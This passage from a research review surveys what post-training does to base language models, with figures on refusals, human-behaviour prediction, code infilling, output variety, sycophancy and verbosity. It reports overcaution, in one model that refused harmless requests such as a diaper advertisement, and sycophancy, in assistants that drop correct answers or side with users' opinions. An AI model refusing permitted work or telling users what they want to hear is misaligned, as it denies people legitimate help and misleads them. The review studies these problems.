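Developers can also start during pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Minder and colleagues added regular persona reflections on safety to the pretraining text, which cut a base model's failures on a safety test from 9.9% to 2.9% before any fine-tuning. But starting early doesn't prevent silly refusals. The same paper reports that SafeLM, another model, declined to write about a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style was "not appropriate", and wouldn't help with an advertisement for diapers because the product was for children.

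Yu and colleagues tried to limit the damage from safety training, without adding tokens, by training only the small group of neurons that already produced refusals in the base model. Averaged over three models and two training methods, this cut harmful responses by 63% and wrongful refusals by 58% compared with ordinary safety training, and the models kept 99.6% of their original performance on general tests.

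## What does training a base model into an assistant make worse?

Developers usually use general tests to check what post-training has made worse. Most of these tests reward correct answers, so they can miss other losses. Assistants become overconfident and refuse some harmless requests. They are also worse than their base models at predicting what people do, filling gaps in code and producing varied text, and in some tests they give in to users more easily.

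### Predicting what people do

Some researchers use language models as stand-ins for human participants. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected a dataset called Psych-201 to see which models suit this best. It contains transcripts from hundreds of behavioral experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key for real words and another for invented ones such as "bunkpunk". In the paper's example, a participant pressed the wrong key for "seaplane". A model that predicts people well has to give such mistakes some probability.

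The score is again −log q, where q is the model's probability for what the participant did. Binz and colleagues expressed the gap between each base model and its post-trained versions as Cohen's d, a difference in averages divided by the standard deviation. In the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model scored better in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These gaps are consistent but small, since by the usual convention even 0.2 is a small effect.

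Newer Qwen base models predict people better than older ones, but the gap between base and instruction-tuned versions has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

Part of the explanation may be that assistants put too much probability on a single answer, while people are inconsistent. But an assistant's most likely answer also matched people's choices less often than the base model's did, so post-training must also have changed which answer the model ranks as most likely. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human shortcuts in reasoning, which later training for correct answers overwrites.

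Using the chat template made the instruction-tuned models' predictions even worse, especially in Qwen3, so the main results are from prompts without it. This fits the earlier evidence that template positions help trigger an assistant's way of answering. Even without the template, the instruction-tuned models were less accurate than their base models, and telling the model the participant's age, nationality or diagnosis made almost no difference.

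### Filling a gap in code

Code editors often need a model to fill in missing code between two existing pieces. Many base models for code learn to do this in pretraining with three special tokens, which mark the code before the gap, the code after it and the place to start writing.

In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned models the same special tokens and measured how many gaps in code they filled correctly. They also tested the models on completing functions from a written description. The table gives some of the percentage scores on SAFIM, a set of 17,720 gaps in four programming languages, and on BigCodeBench's completion tasks.

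| Model | Gaps, base | Gaps, tuned | Completion, base | Completion, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.95 | 46.35 | 39.74 | 46.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.70 | 57.38 | 54.60 | 59.90 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 47.47 | 26.82 | 27.20 | 28.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.26 | 11.02 | 47.00 | 49.40 |

Instruction tuning made the models better at using natural-language descriptions but worse at using the surrounding code, a loss Chang and colleagues call an "instruction-tuning tax". The special tokens hadn't changed, so a token can lose much of its learned effect if later training doesn't maintain it.

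Many of the new errors are boundary failures. In a sample of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's failures on SAFIM, the share with extra or redundant code rose from 10% in the base version to 58% in the tuned one. Some of the drop in performance after tuning may come from formatting, since Chang and colleagues couldn't guarantee that their clean-up of the outputs caught every case. The results on a second test, HumanEval Infilling, are less reliable because, for the two smaller DeepSeek models, the paper's problem-by-problem counts favor the tuned version while its overall scores favor the base version.

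### Less varied text

An assistant asked the same thing 16 times tends to give much the same answer each time. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured this across the published training stages of Olmo 3 7B by comparing the meanings of 16 outputs per prompt on 15 kinds of task. The "Think" version learned from the written reasoning of two other models, the "Instruct" version learned from a wider range of sources, and the "RL-Zero" versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

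| Version | Variety kept | Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100% | 56% |
| RL-Zero | 93% | 50–61% |
| Think | 38% | 93% |
| Instruct | 34% | 80% |

Some of this loss of variety is welcome, because it comes from giving fewer wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct outputs, less than 10% of the loss remained on the programming problems in HumanEval, compared with 57–64% on the mathematics tests and 83% on a test of following format instructions.

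The trade-off is clearer for stories, which have no correct answer. Sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the assistants. A judge model still chose the assistants' stories in over 97% of comparisons. The Think version's stories used more varied wording than the base model's, so an assistant can vary its words while telling nearly the same story.

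Variety is useful in mathematics, where developers sometimes sample several answers and take the most common one. An RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning switched off each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on the first attempt. Taking the most common of 16 answers added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model but only 7 for the Think model, whose correct answers were about half as varied.

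Switching off the Think models' reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block into the template didn't restore their variety, so the loss was in the weights rather than in the format of the reply. The template may add to the loss, however. Karouzos and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yun and colleagues that found that chat templates themselves reduce variety.

Assistants are also worse at keeping to someone else's style. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) gave models the first 500 words of texts by human writers and compared the continuations with the real ones on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or how informal a text is. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest. Its continuations differed from the original style about as much as the second half of a human text differs from the first. Its instruction-tuned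 version failed completely on some texts. In Czech, the base models had no advantage, because most of them repeated fragments or switched to English.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Many researchers blame preference training, since people may prefer responses that agree with them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. In the idealised theory, reinforcement learning from human feedback changes a model's probabilities like this:

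new p(y | x) ∝ old p(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

Here r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and β is the strength of the training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every agreeing response scores one point more than every correction. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If corrections score one point more instead, agreement falls to about 8%.

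Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favor agreement or correction when a prompt contains a mistake. For each of many such prompts, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So preference training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on the prompt. The experiment started with a model that was already instruction-tuned, so it did not test base models.

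Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did include base models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three tests of sycophancy on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each stage of training. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the three models.

| Sycophantic responses | Base | After instruction tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer after a rebuttal | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
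| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

On opinions and advice, most of the increase came before preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. This is good evidence that preference training was not the main direct cause in these models. It may still be an indirect cause, because much of their instruction data came from other assistants that had been through preference training.

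The first row is harder to reconcile with other work. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, base models give up correct answers most often, but *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that they mostly keep them. Both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and the Tülu 3 assistant built on it, so their results must differ largely because of the tests.

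Yao and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions and replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models they could test usually kept their answer, and nearly always did if they had been confident. The released assistants dropped over half of the answers they had been unsure of, and between 6% and 52% of those they had been most confident in. When the reply named a different answer, the Llama base model switched about half the time. Yang and colleagues used specific rebuttals like this, some with arguments and citations. A base model probably treats a specific claim as evidence about how the text should continue, while a bare objection provides little such evidence. Assistants seem to have learned to treat the objection itself as a reason to change their answer.

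Another source of disagreement is that the rate of changed answers depends on two quantities. One is the model's lead, the log of the ratio of its probability for its own answer to its probability for the suggested one. The other is the push, the amount by which a suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 0.6 and a suggested answer 0.2, while an assistant gives them 0.95 and 0.01. If we measure the lead as the natural log of the ratio between the two probabilities, the base model's answer leads by 1.1 and the assistant's by about 4.6. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 changes the base model's answer, but one that reduces it by 3 doesn't change the assistant's, even though it moved the assistant twice as far. Yao and colleagues found that post-training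 made the lead two to twenty times larger. As a result, when the suggestion came before the question, assistants often changed their answers less than base models did, even though they were influenced at least as much. The larger lead also makes an assistant's wrong answers harder to correct.

Role markers don't explain the difference in conversation. Yao and colleagues ran every model with and without the chat template, and the template neither created nor removed the behavior.

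### Saying too much

Shapira and colleagues' theorem applies to any measurable property of a response, including its length. If a model is equally likely to give a 50-token answer and a 150-token answer, and the longer one scores one point more, training with β = 1 raises the average length from 100 tokens to about 123. Training therefore lengthens responses if judges prefer longer ones, as they often do. This is why AlpacaEval, the benchmark Hewitt and colleagues used, corrects for length.

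An assistant can also say too much by giving an answer when the conversation doesn't call for one. *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven assistants, six small open ones and Claude Haiku 4.5, give the right kind of response in a conversation. In one example, an assistant explains an idea of Wittgenstein's and the user replies "Got it." A suitable response is "Glad to help clarify!", but a model may instead explain the idea again, starting with "In other words".

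The assistants responded suitably to 75.2% of such closing remarks, and in 81% of their failures they gave a further answer. After remarks like "never mind", they responded suitably 83.6% of the time. When the user asked them to repeat what they had just said, they did so only 21.2% of the time and usually paraphrased instead. The prompts included an instruction to keep turns to about one sentence.

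A working stop token doesn't help here. The second explanation of Wittgenstein is a complete sentence, and the model predicts the stop token at the end of it, as it was trained to. The model went wrong at the first word, so a higher stopping probability might cut the sentence off in the middle, but it wouldn't turn an explanation into an acknowledgement. However, NC-Bench also accepts silence after a closing remark, so a model could pass by predicting the stop token immediately. To do that at the right times, it would still have to detect when the user doesn't want an answer.

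Moore and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness discourages short acknowledgements, at least in the Llama models. But they didn't compare stages of training, and NC-Bench includes no base models, so it can't show that post-training made this problem worse. Base models also have a problem with running on.

### How much depends on the recipe

These problems may come from particular training recipes rather than from post-training in general, since their severity differs between assistants. In the basic part of NC-Bench, the two Qwen models responded suitably to 95% and 100% of closing remarks, and the two Llama models to 55% and 60%. In the sycophancy tests, OLMo-2 assistants gave up all of their most firmly held answers when the user named a different one, while Qwen2.5 assistants gave up only about a quarter.

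Which abilities get worse can also depend on the training recipe. When Chang and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Coder 7B base model on two public sets of coding instructions, its average score for filling gaps fell by only about 2%. But its BigCodeBench completion score fell from 39.74 to 27.90, whereas Qwen's own recipe had raised it to 46.50.

Instruction tuning on two models' reasoning also removed 62% of Olmo 3's variety. Further training on data from more sources restored a median of 40% of the loss, but preference training then removed most of that gain, and the two assistants ended up about equally uniform. RL-Zero kept the variety but was much less accurate. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that broader data can delay the loss, but that avoiding it probably requires a different training objective.

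To stop training from increasing sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a user's mistake. They calculate the smallest penalty that would do this, but haven't tested it in training. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when software picked the highest-scoring of several responses.

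Further training can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the Psych-201 data, and found that it predicted people better on experiments it hadn't trained on. The average gain was 0.28, about twice the average loss from reasoning training. But Centaur was trained to predict participants rather than help users, so it doesn't show that one model can do both well.
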